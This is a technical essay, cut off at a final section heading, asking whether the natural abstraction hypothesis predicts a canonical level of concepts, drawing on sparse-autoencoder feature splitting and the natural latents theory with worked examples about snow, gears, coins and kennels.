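# Does the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Predict a Canonical Level of Concepts?

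## The hypothesis, and what a canonical level of concepts would be

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a few variables are enough to summarise most parts of the physical world, that people use those summaries as their everyday concepts, and that a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), developed the idea in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. An early version appears in *Alignment By Default* (2020), and the standard wording comes from *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

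Researchers can now use a tool to extract large numbers of concept-like units from neural networks. Larger versions of the tool tend to extract narrower units. The sets of units differ in level, meaning how finely a set of concepts divides its subject. For example, "terrier" is at a finer level than "animal". If capable minds all arrive at much the same concepts, one might expect a network to have a level of its own, and wonder why the level of the extracted units changes with the size of the tool.

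### Three claims about summaries

Wentworth's usual example is a tree. A full physical description would list the position of every molecule in it, but someone across a field needs almost none of this information to predict how the tree will affect the view, the shade or the ground beneath it. Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that noise, here the jostling of the air between the tree and the observer, wipes out information about individual molecules before it reaches anything distant, leaving a short summary that we call "tree".

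Wentworth's 2021 post divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant "far away". Distance in space is the plainest sense of that phrase, but Wentworth allows others.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in day-to-day thought and language.
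- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The argument for convergence starts from limited capacity. A simulation that followed every molecule in a forest could predict the forest perfectly without containing anything that stood for a tree. No real system can hold that much information, so one that predicts well has to use summaries. Noise wipes out the same details for every observer, so their summaries should resemble each other. The argument also assumes that different systems need to predict similar things. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) make this premise explicit in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, and think it holds for most systems. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction but can ignore the motion of each hair, and the same would hold for a creature that dealt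 with the cat for a quite different reason.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human compatibility as empirical claims, but he regards convergence as more mathematical, something one would hope to prove theorems about. He admitted in 2021 that he was not sure what those theorems should be. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner could find no theorem that implied any form of convergence, and they advised readers to base their belief in it on examples and experiments.

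To test convergence, Wentworth proposed training a model in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the model. This requires a method for checking which concepts a trained system has learned, which he did not have at the time. He wanted something like a thermometer that one could point at a system to get its abstractions in a standard form.

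### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Most of the evidence about feature splitting comes from sparse autoencoders, which are not that thermometer and were built for other reasons.

A neural network turns its input, such as a passage of text, into a list of numbers at each layer. Each number is the activation of one artificial neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many neurons do not stand for a single concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

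They suspected that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each one a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations. The mixtures overlap, but this seldom does much harm because only a few concepts are relevant to any one passage. One of the directions they found responds to Arabic script. At least 27 neurons contribute appreciably to it, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mix of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed it.

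A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that searches for such directions. It takes in the first network's activation vectors and tries to rebuild each of them out of a small number of ingredients. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an equation for each of its two halves, the encoder and the decoder. In simpler symbols, the two equations are

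$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + b)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + c$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, a list of *n* numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights *E*, adds a constant list *b*, and applies a function σ that makes most of the results zero and the rest positive. The result, **f**(**x**), is a list of *m* numbers that give the strength of each of *m* directions in this input. The directions are the columns of a second table, *D*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds another constant list *c* to get **x̂**, its reconstruction of **x**.

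Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The function *S* is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more directions are active or as they are active more strongly; Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the strengths. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two. A high λ produces descriptions with few ingredients and a worse fit. (Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* largest strengths, and some add a term to the loss that revives directions which have fallen out of use.)

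The result is a dictionary, a list of directions called dictionary features, only a few of which are active at once. The loss has no term for meaning or for what the rest of the network does with the activations. Researchers add a label such as "Arabic script" afterwards, when they look at the texts on which a feature is active, and they have to check separately that the feature affects the model's output in a way that fits the label.

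The experimenter chooses the dictionary size *m*, the number of directions, before training begins. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with sizes from 768 to 98,304, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

In the GPT-2 series, the average reconstruction error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. The gains shrank as the dictionaries grew but never stopped, so the error does not single out a best size. Bricken and colleagues had at first hoped to use a more principled criterion, choosing the dictionary that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. They gave it up because the score did not generally track how interpretable the features looked.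 So far, researchers still have to choose *m* themselves, and they choose it in different ways.

The choice of dictionary size affects which concepts appear. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary trained on the same network has several narrower features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Only the number of available directions has changed.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Much of the early work with these dictionaries rested on the hope that a large enough one would list the network's "true features". Leask and colleagues make this hope precise. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves out nothing that is needed) and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). A set can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

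Uniqueness alone can fail, as in an example adapted from Chan, Lang and Jenner of two particles of equal mass on a line. We can describe the particles by their positions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, or by their centre of mass, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, and their separation, *x*₁ − *x*₂. Either pair of numbers fixes the state entirely, with nothing superfluous. Physicists use both pairs, and nothing about the particles makes one a better set of units than the other.

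Completeness can also fail on its own. If a dictionary had one feature for each chemical element except tellurium, every feature could be exactly right and the dictionary would still be incomplete. Leask and colleagues cite a similar real case from work at Anthropic, in which a larger dictionary had features for particular elements that a smaller one did not represent.

Suppose that a network deals with red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles, and that every dictionary anyone trains on it contains the same nine features, one for each coloured shape. This list is complete and, by stipulation, unique, but it is not atomic. "Blue square" is made up of "blue" and "square", so six features, three for colour and three for shape, would be enough.

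The example also shows that "atomic" is ambiguous, because a concept can be divided in more than one way. We can divide the things it covers, as when animals divide into dogs, cats and so on, or we can divide its meaning, as with the blue square. Dividing by coverage breaks up broad concepts and makes narrow ones look like atoms. But a terrier is a dog with some further properties, so dividing by meaning breaks up the narrow concepts. To test for division by meaning, Leask and colleagues ask whether one feature's direction is a combination of a few others. A finer level is therefore not automatically more atomic, and a larger dictionary need not be any closer to a canonical set than a small one.

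A canonical set would at least settle the question of level, because the network rather than the experimenter would determine which level or levels its members occupied. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size delivers such a set. They acknowledge that they tested only two language models and did not include the very largest dictionaries, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Bricken and colleagues had also declined to say whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, although they thought that similar features in separately trained models suggested the former.

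### What would count against the hypothesis

The same network yields different concepts at different dictionary sizes, which raises the question of whether any level is the network's own. Whether the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that there is such a level is a separate question. Feature splitting alone doesn't show that networks have no preferred level, or that the hypothesis is false. That argument needs two more premises. First, the level of a dictionary's features must reflect how the network itself divides the world, and not just how many directions the experimenter allowed. Otherwise, splitting is a fact about autoencoders. Second, the hypothesis must require capable learners to share a single level. If it allows for concepts at many levels, it is consistent with a network from which one can extract both broad and narrow concepts.

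In the 2021 wording, "approximately the same" concepts could mean that different minds use the same concepts at the same level, or that they use different parts of a shared set. One of the first commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noticed a similar gap and proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. The success of low-dimensional summaries across the sciences supports the useful version. The unique version adds that there is only one natural theory of any given phenomenon, which the commenter doubted because competing scientific schools exist. Even the unique version is not quite a claim about level, since there might be exactly one natural way to divide animals coarsely and exactly one natural way to divide them finely. Chan, Lang and Jenner's list of gaps in the theory includes the related question of whether levels of abstraction are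 clearly separable or whether one can move smoothly from each to the next.

The answer matters to anyone who wants to understand a model's knowledge in human terms. As Wentworth points out, people care about trees, cars and other people, not the quantum states that make them up, so instructing or examining a machine requires translating between its concepts and ours. Translation is easiest where the concepts correspond one to one. Suppose an inspector wants to know when a model is dealing with poisons. A small dictionary might have one feature for poisons, while a large one might have forty features for particular toxins and none that covers them all. If she watches only one of the forty, she will miss most of what she is looking for, and she has to know that they belong together before she can watch them all.

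## Seventeen kinds of snow: what the hypothesis claims about levels

Wentworth discussed the question of level in the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A commenter had pointed out that human concepts depend partly on human instincts and history, and thought this a bigger problem for "justice" than for "trees". Wentworth agreed that people's needs affect which concepts they use. A prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, for example, would probably never see snow or use the concept. But he claimed that the set of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another. On this view, if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, they have the same notion, even if they would define the word differently.

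He added that people could also use finer abstractions, such as seventeen notions of snow among Arctic peoples, and that each of these would still be unambiguous. The seventeen notions are only an illustration. He cites no research on Arctic languages, and his argument doesn't depend on how many words for snow any language has. He thinks a mind could have one notion of snow, seventeen or none without contradicting the hypothesis.

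### What discreteness rules out

Wentworth supports discreteness with a rough calculation about how quickly people learn words, which he gave in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). An image of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and the number of ways to sort those forms into apples and non-apples is 2 raised to that number. A learner that started with no preference among these ways of sorting would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must start with far fewer candidates.

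The short list of candidate meanings can still include concepts at several levels. A child who sees one apple and hears "apple" can't yet tell whether the word means apples, fruit in general, or that particular variety. A few more examples will show which is right, so the speed of learning is good evidence that there are few candidates, but not that they are all at one level.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner split the convergence claim into four parts:

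- **1a.** Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. They all draw on one relatively small body of information, and most information about the world appears in none of them.
- **1b.** The space of abstractions that these systems use is roughly discrete.
- **1c.** Most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but would pick it up from a few examples.
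- **1d.** Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. The converse is no part of the claim, so there may be natural abstractions that no human uses.

They explain 1b with a rotating gear, which has a rotational velocity ω and a temperature *T*. Both are natural abstractions. But a system could also track only a weighted sum of the two,

$$q = a\,\omega + b\,T$$

for some fixed numbers *a* and *b*. Each choice of *a* and *b* keeps slightly different information about the gear, and by changing them gradually one can slide from velocity to temperature without a gap. Claim 1a would allow every mind to have its own *q*, since each *q* comes from the same body of information. Claim 1b excludes this: velocity and temperature are on the list, and arbitrary mixtures of them are not.

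Chan, Lang and Jenner don't expect abstractions to be perfectly discrete. Minds with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of an abstraction, so some ambiguity will remain. The claim is that this ambiguity is too small to make neighbouring abstractions blend into each other.

The mathematics that they reviewed does not establish this. It describes natural abstractions as functions of redundant information, which is information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. Any small patch of the gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear is turning, and the same goes for its temperature. But anyone who can recover ω and *T* from a patch can also calculate *q*, so redundancy does not exclude the mixtures. The theory in 2023 picked out all the redundant information at once and had no result that broke it up into separate concepts.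 (A later uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen how to divide the system into parts.)

The gear example also doesn't address the question of level, because velocity and temperature are different properties of one object and neither is a finer version of the other. Wentworth gave a more relevant example in reply to a second commenter, who had argued that concepts should vary continuously with small changes in a system's values, algorithms, training and senses. The example is a picture of data points in six clumps, arranged as two rows of three. Different clustering algorithms will disagree slightly about where each cluster ends. But he expects them to find the six clumps, the two rows, the three columns, or, if the algorithm is bad, one big cluster. He does not expect a continuum of results between six and one.

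So his own example of discreteness contains several levels. The rows and columns also do not form a single scale from coarse to fine, because each row includes points from all three columns, and neither grouping subdivides the other.

### Three readings

The hypothesis is open to at least three readings, which have different implications for levels.

On the single-level reading, all capable learners divide the world at the same level. This fits the 2021 phrase "approximately-the-same summaries" and slides in which Wentworth describes a wide range of architectures converging on approximately the same abstract concepts. Two capable learners would refute this reading if they observed the same world and predicted it well, but one had a broad concept and the other had only narrower ones. People with one notion of snow and people with seventeen would come close to that, and Wentworth himself raises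 the case as something the hypothesis allows. He is therefore unlikely to have meant "the same" in the single-level sense.

On the many-level reading, natural abstractions form a set of clearly separate concepts at many levels, and each learner uses some of them. The remark about snow, the six clumps, the word "subsets" in 1a and all of 1b support this reading. It would be evidence against it if someone trained many models under slightly different conditions and found their concepts spread evenly over the whole range between "snow" and "powder snow", because there would then be no separate concepts for the models to learn. In the human equivalent, which Wentworth described to AXRP, people who use a word with no natural abstraction behind it keep confusing each other because nobody has quite the same concept.

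The capacity-dependent reading adds that learners with similar capacity and needs pick the same levels. Nobody in these exchanges states this outright, but several remarks suggest it. Wentworth says that an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. He thinks a mind's values affect which of the available abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available. Chan, Lang and Jenner qualify 1c by noting that larger systems may track things in more detail than human minds can handle. A commenter on the 2021 post suggested that a large model might separate grip strength from arm strength where a small one has to combine them.

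These remarks imply that level varies with capacity and needs. The capacity-dependent reading requires the stronger claim that capacity and needs determine the level, which the remarks do not imply. Two training runs that differed only in their random starting weights but settled at different levels would refute that reading.

One commenter offered a human case that comes close. Traditional Polynesian navigators travel between islands by imagining a third "reference" island and tracking its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to work out what the navigators were describing, and the navigators had great trouble with the bird's-eye maps Western sailors use. Both groups of sailors have human brains and want to get from one island to another, yet they use different concepts. It isn't a clean counterexample, because their tools differ and the two systems differ in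 kind more than in level.

A defender could answer by counting tools as part of a learner's needs, but would then have to count its senses too. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that, for any abstraction a system forms, one could probably build another system, with different senses, that doesn't form it. People born with much blurrier senses, for example, would lack many concepts that now seem obvious. Each added condition makes the capacity-dependent reading easier to defend but less informative, because it then covers only learners that were already nearly identical.

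The texts support the many-level reading, which does not entail a preferred level. Suppose Ana has a single notion of snow, while Ben has seventeen narrower notions and no general one. They draw on the same set of abstractions, as 1a requires, and the set has gaps between its members, as 1b requires. Each could learn the other's concepts, which satisfies 1c, and neither conflicts with 1d. All four claims hold, but Ana and Ben have no level in common. This could be so even if they had equally good brains and lived in the same village.

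Anyone who uses feature splitting as evidence against the hypothesis must therefore assume something stronger than these four claims, most obviously the single-level reading. The capacity-dependent reading is less useful here because it compares different learners, while feature splitting involves only one network.

### How much a summary of *n* bits can capture

The world might still favour certain levels, even if the hypothesis does not entail this. A question from the commenter who prompted the remark about snow suggests how to find out. The commenter asked what happens when even the best short summary of a system is too long for a mind to hold. How much of the information relevant far away can one capture in *n* bits, and as *n* grows, does the curve have distinct regimes or look the same at every scale?

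Here is one way to make the question precise. A summary of *n* bits can sort situations into 2^*n* groups. Let *E*(*n*) be the smallest average squared error that anyone could achieve in predicting some distant effect from such a summary. *E*(0) is then the error of someone who has no information and always guesses the average. The share of the relevance that *n* bits can capture is

$$R(n) = 1 - \frac{E(n)}{E(0)}$$

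Suppose first that the distant effect takes the values 0, 1, 100 and 101 equally often. Someone who always guesses the average, 50.5, has an average squared error of 2,500.25. One bit can separate the low pair from the high pair, which reduces the error to 0.25, so *R*(1) is 99.99%. A second bit removes the remaining error. The curve rises steeply up to one bit and is almost flat after it. A learner with room for three groups gains almost nothing over one with room for two, so learners of rather different capacities have good reason to stop at two groups. Two groups would then be a preferred level in a fairly strong sense.

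Now suppose the effect is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 101. The best summary divides the range into equal intervals, and *R*(*n*) = 1 − 4^(−*n*), which gives 75% for one bit, 93.75% for two and about 98.4% for three. Every extra bit removes three quarters of the remaining error, so there is no natural place to stop, and a learner's level depends entirely on how many bits it can store.

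The smooth case is also a problem for the many-level reading. The best division into two groups cuts the range in the middle, while the best division into three cuts it at one third and two thirds. A learner with room for three groups therefore has a middle group that straddles the two-group learner's boundary, not just finer versions of the same groups. The boundaries would also shift if a learner cared a little more about accuracy at one end of the range. In the example with four values, by contrast, the boundary can go anywhere between 1 and 100 without changing the two groups.

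The discussion under the 2021 post contains only hints about which kind of curve is typical of the real world, which is an empirical question. One commenter expected diminishing returns beyond some number of dimensions, but warned that the curve might have no sharp bend. A model with enough dimensions for the gas laws could predict a little better if it also included air currents in the box. Another commenter recalled that two dimensions capture about 80% of the variation in about eight characteristics of plant species, such as seed size, height and leaf thickness, and saw no clear reason to stop at two, or to go beyond one.

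Each system would also have more than one curve. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's rotational velocity matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to someone in another galaxy, because noise has wiped it out. Direction can matter too. The host of AXRP imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside, and Wentworth agreed that the abstraction could depend on which way one looked. A step in one of these curves would mark a preferred level for predicting a particular effect at a particular distance. A level would be preferable in general only if many of the curves had steps in the same place.

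The commenter also suspected that values matter more when a mind has to leave something out. The best way to compress a summary does not depend on what anyone wants unless the summary has to lose relevant information. Suppose two facts about the snow on a slope matter at a distance: whether it is about to slide and whether it is firm enough to build with. A mind with room for both can keep both, whatever its goals. With room for only one, a climber would want to know about the slide and a builder about the firmness.

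Wentworth replied that people can refer to a summary without being able to hold it in memory. The DNA sequence that trees of one kind share is far too long for anyone to remember, but people can still talk about it, study it and know which sequence they mean. This explains how limited minds can share a reference, but not how they choose what to keep. He also did not settle the shape of the curve.

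### Too many natural abstractions

Having many natural abstractions might be inconvenient even if they were all separate. Charlie Steiner (2022), in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, considers an alignment plan that assumes human values are a natural abstraction, so that people can direct an AI system towards them by activating a concept it already has. Steiner worries that people have many concepts called "human values", each belonging to a different way of talking about people, whereas the usual worry is that human values might not be natural. He thinks that if one of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are. He adds that abstractions could form a continuum instead of being discrete.

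Wentworth could accept many similar but separate abstractions. He told AXRP that a whale belongs at least on the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters, that the two categories are not mutually exclusive, and that which is more useful depends on whether you are studying its body shape or its genome. Having many candidates makes it only slightly harder to indicate which concept you mean. If there are sixteen and each example rules out half of the remaining ones, four examples are enough. A continuum is a more serious problem because it contradicts 1b. A finite number of examples could then narrow the range but not single out one concept exactly. Steiner says only that a continuum is possible and gives no argument that one exists.

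*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply its author calls "unconfident", argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. It proposes two measures of a concept's naturalness: how many of the algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour it, and how easy it is to locate in most efficient representations of the universe. (As written, the reply weights each algorithm inversely to its efficiency, which would count the least efficient ones most. Presumably the author meant the opposite.) AI systems would then use the most natural concept in each cluster of similar ones. For human values, the reply suggests something like a minimal model of what the acceptable versions have in common.

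A commenter objected that this seemed to concede the point, since the concept a system learned would not be the values people wanted it to pursue. Another comment defended the minimal model as a safe target for an AI system but gave no argument.

Even if abstractions do differ in naturalness, it is difficult to identify a preferred level by looking for the most natural ones. Many minds have a concept of snow but not of powder snow, and probably few have the reverse. A measure that counts how many learners favour a concept will therefore tend to rank "snow" above "powder snow", and may rank "substance" above both, so the top-ranked concept could be too broad for most purposes. Ranking concepts by how easy they are to locate might produce a different order, and the reply gives no rule for combining the two measures.

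A ranking also does not determine which concepts a learner will use. A skier keeps the concept "powder snow" even though fewer minds share it than share "snow". The inference from "most natural" to "what AI systems would use" is plausible where concepts compete for the same role, as rival versions of "human values" might. But concepts at different levels mostly serve different purposes, and a mind can have concepts at more than one level.

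Degrees of naturalness would not remove a continuum either. Naturalness might rise smoothly to a peak, with concepts on either side almost as natural as the best one. Learners would then settle on similar but not identical concepts. They would match exactly only if the peak were sharp. A sharp peak, like a step in *R*(*n*), would be a fact about the world, and the reply includes no evidence for one.

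## Four animals in two kennels: what the theory of natural latents fixes

In 2021 Wentworth had no theorem about when two minds must share a concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supplies one. If a learner's concept meets two conditions, any other learner that makes the same predictions and fully explains them has the information needed to reconstruct that concept. For a given way of dividing the observations into parts, essentially only one concept can meet both conditions.

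The theory's conditions compare parts of the observations with each other, so someone has to choose the parts first. This choice is needed even though *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to the theory, describes the concepts the theory picks out, very roughly, as neither too specific nor too general, which sounds like a preferred level.

### Two conditions on a hidden variable

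The theory concerns learners that build probability models of what they observe. The observations come in parts, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, such as readings taken at different places. A model may also contain latent variables, which the learner never observes directly but uses to explain its observations. If you could see only the motion of molecules, temperature would be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell treat concepts as latent variables.

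A latent variable Λ (a capital lambda) *mediates* between the parts if they are independent of each other given its value:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda] \times \cdots \times P[X_n \mid \Lambda]$$

Such a variable accounts for all the statistical dependence between the parts. For example, if you already know exactly how a die is biased, seeing the first 500 rolls doesn't help you predict the next 500.

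A variable is *redundant* if you can work it out from each part alone, like the rotational velocity of the gear. For every part there is some function *f* that recovers it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = \cdots = f_n(X_n)$$

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. If a variable omits something the parts share, the parts stay correlated given that variable, so mediation rules out variables that are too coarse. Redundancy rules out variables that are too fine, because a detail that appears in only one part can't be recovered from the others. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion in one chunk barely helps you predict the motion in another, as long as the chunks are not too close together.

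Many sets of parts have no natural latent. For example, two flips of a coin with an unknown bias are correlated, since heads on the first makes heads on the second more likely. The bias would explain the correlation, but nobody can work it out from one flip. Wentworth and Lorell give an exact test for two parts. The parts have a natural latent only if they are independent given everything they are certain to agree on, in which case that shared information is a natural latent.

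### Why two natural latents must match

The central theorem concerns two variables that may come from different models. If Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The idea behind the proof is that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain all the information about Λ′, and Λ accounts for all the information they share, so Λ must also contain the information about Λ′.

In the exact case, let *p* be the probability that Λ′ equals some particular *v*, given a particular value of Λ. We can calculate Λ′ from *X*₁ or from *X*₂. The two parts are independent given Λ, so the chance that both calculations give *v* is *p* × *p*. But the two calculations always agree, so that chance is also *p*. Hence *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1. This is true for every *v*, so Λ determines Λ′.

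Suppose Λ is a natural latent. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest summary that still explains how the parts are related. Because it also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest summary that one can read off each part. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. They contain the same information and can differ only in its encoding, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

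The theorem also covers approximate cases. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. *H*(Λ′ | Λ) stands for the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. With two parts, Wentworth and Lorell's bound is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here ε_med is the dependence between the parts that Λ fails to explain, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Λ′ given one part.

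In one worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so either batch almost determines it, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

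The majority is too coarse to be a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, but knowing only that most flips are heads isn't enough to predict that. Knowing the bias is enough, and either batch gives a fairly precise estimate of it, so the bias is approximately natural.

### What Alice can count on

Wentworth and Lorell apply these results to translation between models. Alice and Bob have separate models that make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and in each model the latent variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice is guaranteed that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate hers, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

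One direction follows from the theorem, because Bob's variable is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. The other direction follows because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his variable. It mediates trivially, since once you know *X*₁ there is nothing left in it to be correlated with *X*₂. He could equally use *X*₂. To allow for both choices, Alice needs a variable that she can calculate from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

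The guarantee is only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's. It can contain much more, so the two of them may have concepts at different levels even when they agree on the parts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why learners would tend to settle on the natural latent itself. Limited capacity again favours the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that must not depend on any single input would favour information present in all of its inputs. They offer this as an intuition and say that convergence was not the paper's main focus.

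The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the parts. The paper allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but no difference between their predictions. A large network usually predicts better than a small one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to such a pair.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the two agents can agree, or converge, on some way to divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂. This assumption matters more for the question of level, because the uniqueness result and every statement about mediation or redundancy refer to that division.

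### The kennels

An example that is not from the paper shows how much depends on the division. Two kennels each hold two animals, and three fair coins determine their species and breeds. Coin *G* determines whether all four animals are dogs or all four are cats. Coin *F*₁ determines whether kennel 1 has a short-haired or a long-haired breed, and *F*₂ does the same for kennel 2. The two animals in a kennel are always the same breed. We ignore everything else about the animals, so each one in kennel 1 is described by the pair (*G*, *F*₁) and each one in kennel 2 by (*G*, *F*₂).

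Suppose first that the two parts are the two kennels. You can tell the species from either kennel, and once you know it, knowing the breed in one kennel doesn't help you predict the breed in the other. The natural latent is *G*, which is 1 bit of information. Adding *F*₁ would break redundancy, because kennel 2 contains no information about it.

Now let the parts be the two animals in kennel 1. They share a breed as well as a species, so *G* no longer mediates. If you know only that both are dogs, you can still learn that one is short-haired by seeing that the other is. The natural latent is (*G*, *F*₁), which is 2 bits.

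Finally, the four animals can be regrouped into two mixed pairs, each with one animal from each kennel. Each pair shows all three coins, so the two pairs contain the same information. The natural latent is (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂), which is 3 bits.

The first comparison gives a concept like "dog", and the second gives a finer one like "short-haired dog". The third gives a description of the whole arrangement, such as "dogs, short-haired in kennel 1 and long-haired in kennel 2". This description contains the most information, but it doesn't pick out a narrower kind of animal.

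All three answers are exact, and each is unique given its choice of parts. If Alice always compares kennels and Bob always compares animals within kennel 1, both could apply the theory correctly and end up with concepts at different levels. Anyone can work out Alice's "dog" from Bob's "short-haired dog", but not the other way round.

### The four animals taken singly

In this example, the four animals treated as separate parts have no natural latent, because it would have to suit every grouping at once. Using the smallest parts available therefore doesn't avoid the choice among these comparisons.

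Suppose that some variable Λ is a natural latent over *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃ and *X*₄, and group these parts into *Y*₁ = (*X*₁, *X*₂) and *Y*₂ = (*X*₃, *X*₄). Mediation over the single parts gives

$$P[Y_1, Y_2 \mid \Lambda] = \underbrace{P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]}_{P[Y_1 \mid \Lambda]} \times \underbrace{P[X_3 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_4 \mid \Lambda]}_{P[Y_2 \mid \Lambda]}$$

so Λ mediates between the groups as well. Redundancy carries over because anyone who can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone can also work it out from a group that contains *X*₁. The same argument covers any number of parts and any way of sorting them into separate groups. A natural latent over fine parts therefore stays natural when the parts are grouped.

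If the four single animals had a natural latent, it would also be natural between the two kennels, so by uniqueness it would contain the same information as *G*, which is 1 bit. It would also be natural between the mixed pairs, so it would contain the same information as (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂), which is 3 bits. No variable can contain the same information as both, so the four single animals have no natural latent.

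The candidates also fail by a wide margin. *G* is perfectly redundant, but it leaves 2 bits of dependence among the four animals. Given the species, each animal's breed has 1 bit of uncertainty, which adds up to 4 bits when the animals are counted separately. But animals in the same kennel share a breed, so the joint uncertainty is only 2 bits, and the 2-bit difference is the remaining dependence. (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂) leaves no dependence, but seeing one animal doesn't reveal the breed in the other kennel, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

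No cleverer variable gets both errors close to zero. Let *m* be the dependence that some variable Λ leaves among the four animals, and let *r* be the largest uncertainty about Λ given a single animal. Grouping the animals cannot increase either error, so we can apply Wentworth and Lorell's bound twice. Between the kennels, *G* mediates exactly, so someone who knows *G* has at most 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Λ. Between the mixed pairs, (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂) is exactly redundant, so someone who knows Λ has at most *m* bits of uncertainty about the three coins. But someone who knows only *G* is missing 2 bits about the three coins, and therefore

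$$m + 2r \ge 2$$

*G* exactly meets this limit, with *m* = 2 and *r* = 0, and so does (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂), with *m* = 0 and *r* = 1. At least one of the two errors must be two thirds of a bit or more, in a system of only 3 bits.

A defender might respond that redundancy across every animal is too strong a requirement. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* makes a similar point about the general theory. Showing that two agents' latents match requires redundancy over only two or three parts, so one can combine many small parts into a few large ones. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend combining parts because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. But combining the animals raises the question of how to group them again.

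The other option is to weaken the redundancy condition, so that a variable only has to be recoverable when any one part is missing. Wentworth and Lorell in effect do this in their die example, where they point out that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. Their definition would require a single roll to be enough. Under the weaker condition, the four single animals do have a natural latent, (*G*, *F*₁, *F*₂), because any three of them reveal all three coins.

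The answer still depends on how the animals are divided. With only two parts, leaving one out leaves only the other, so the weak and strong conditions are equivalent. The kennels therefore still give 1 bit, while the single animals now give 3. Under the weaker condition, a variable that is natural over fine parts can stop being natural when the parts are grouped.

### Whether the world picks the parts

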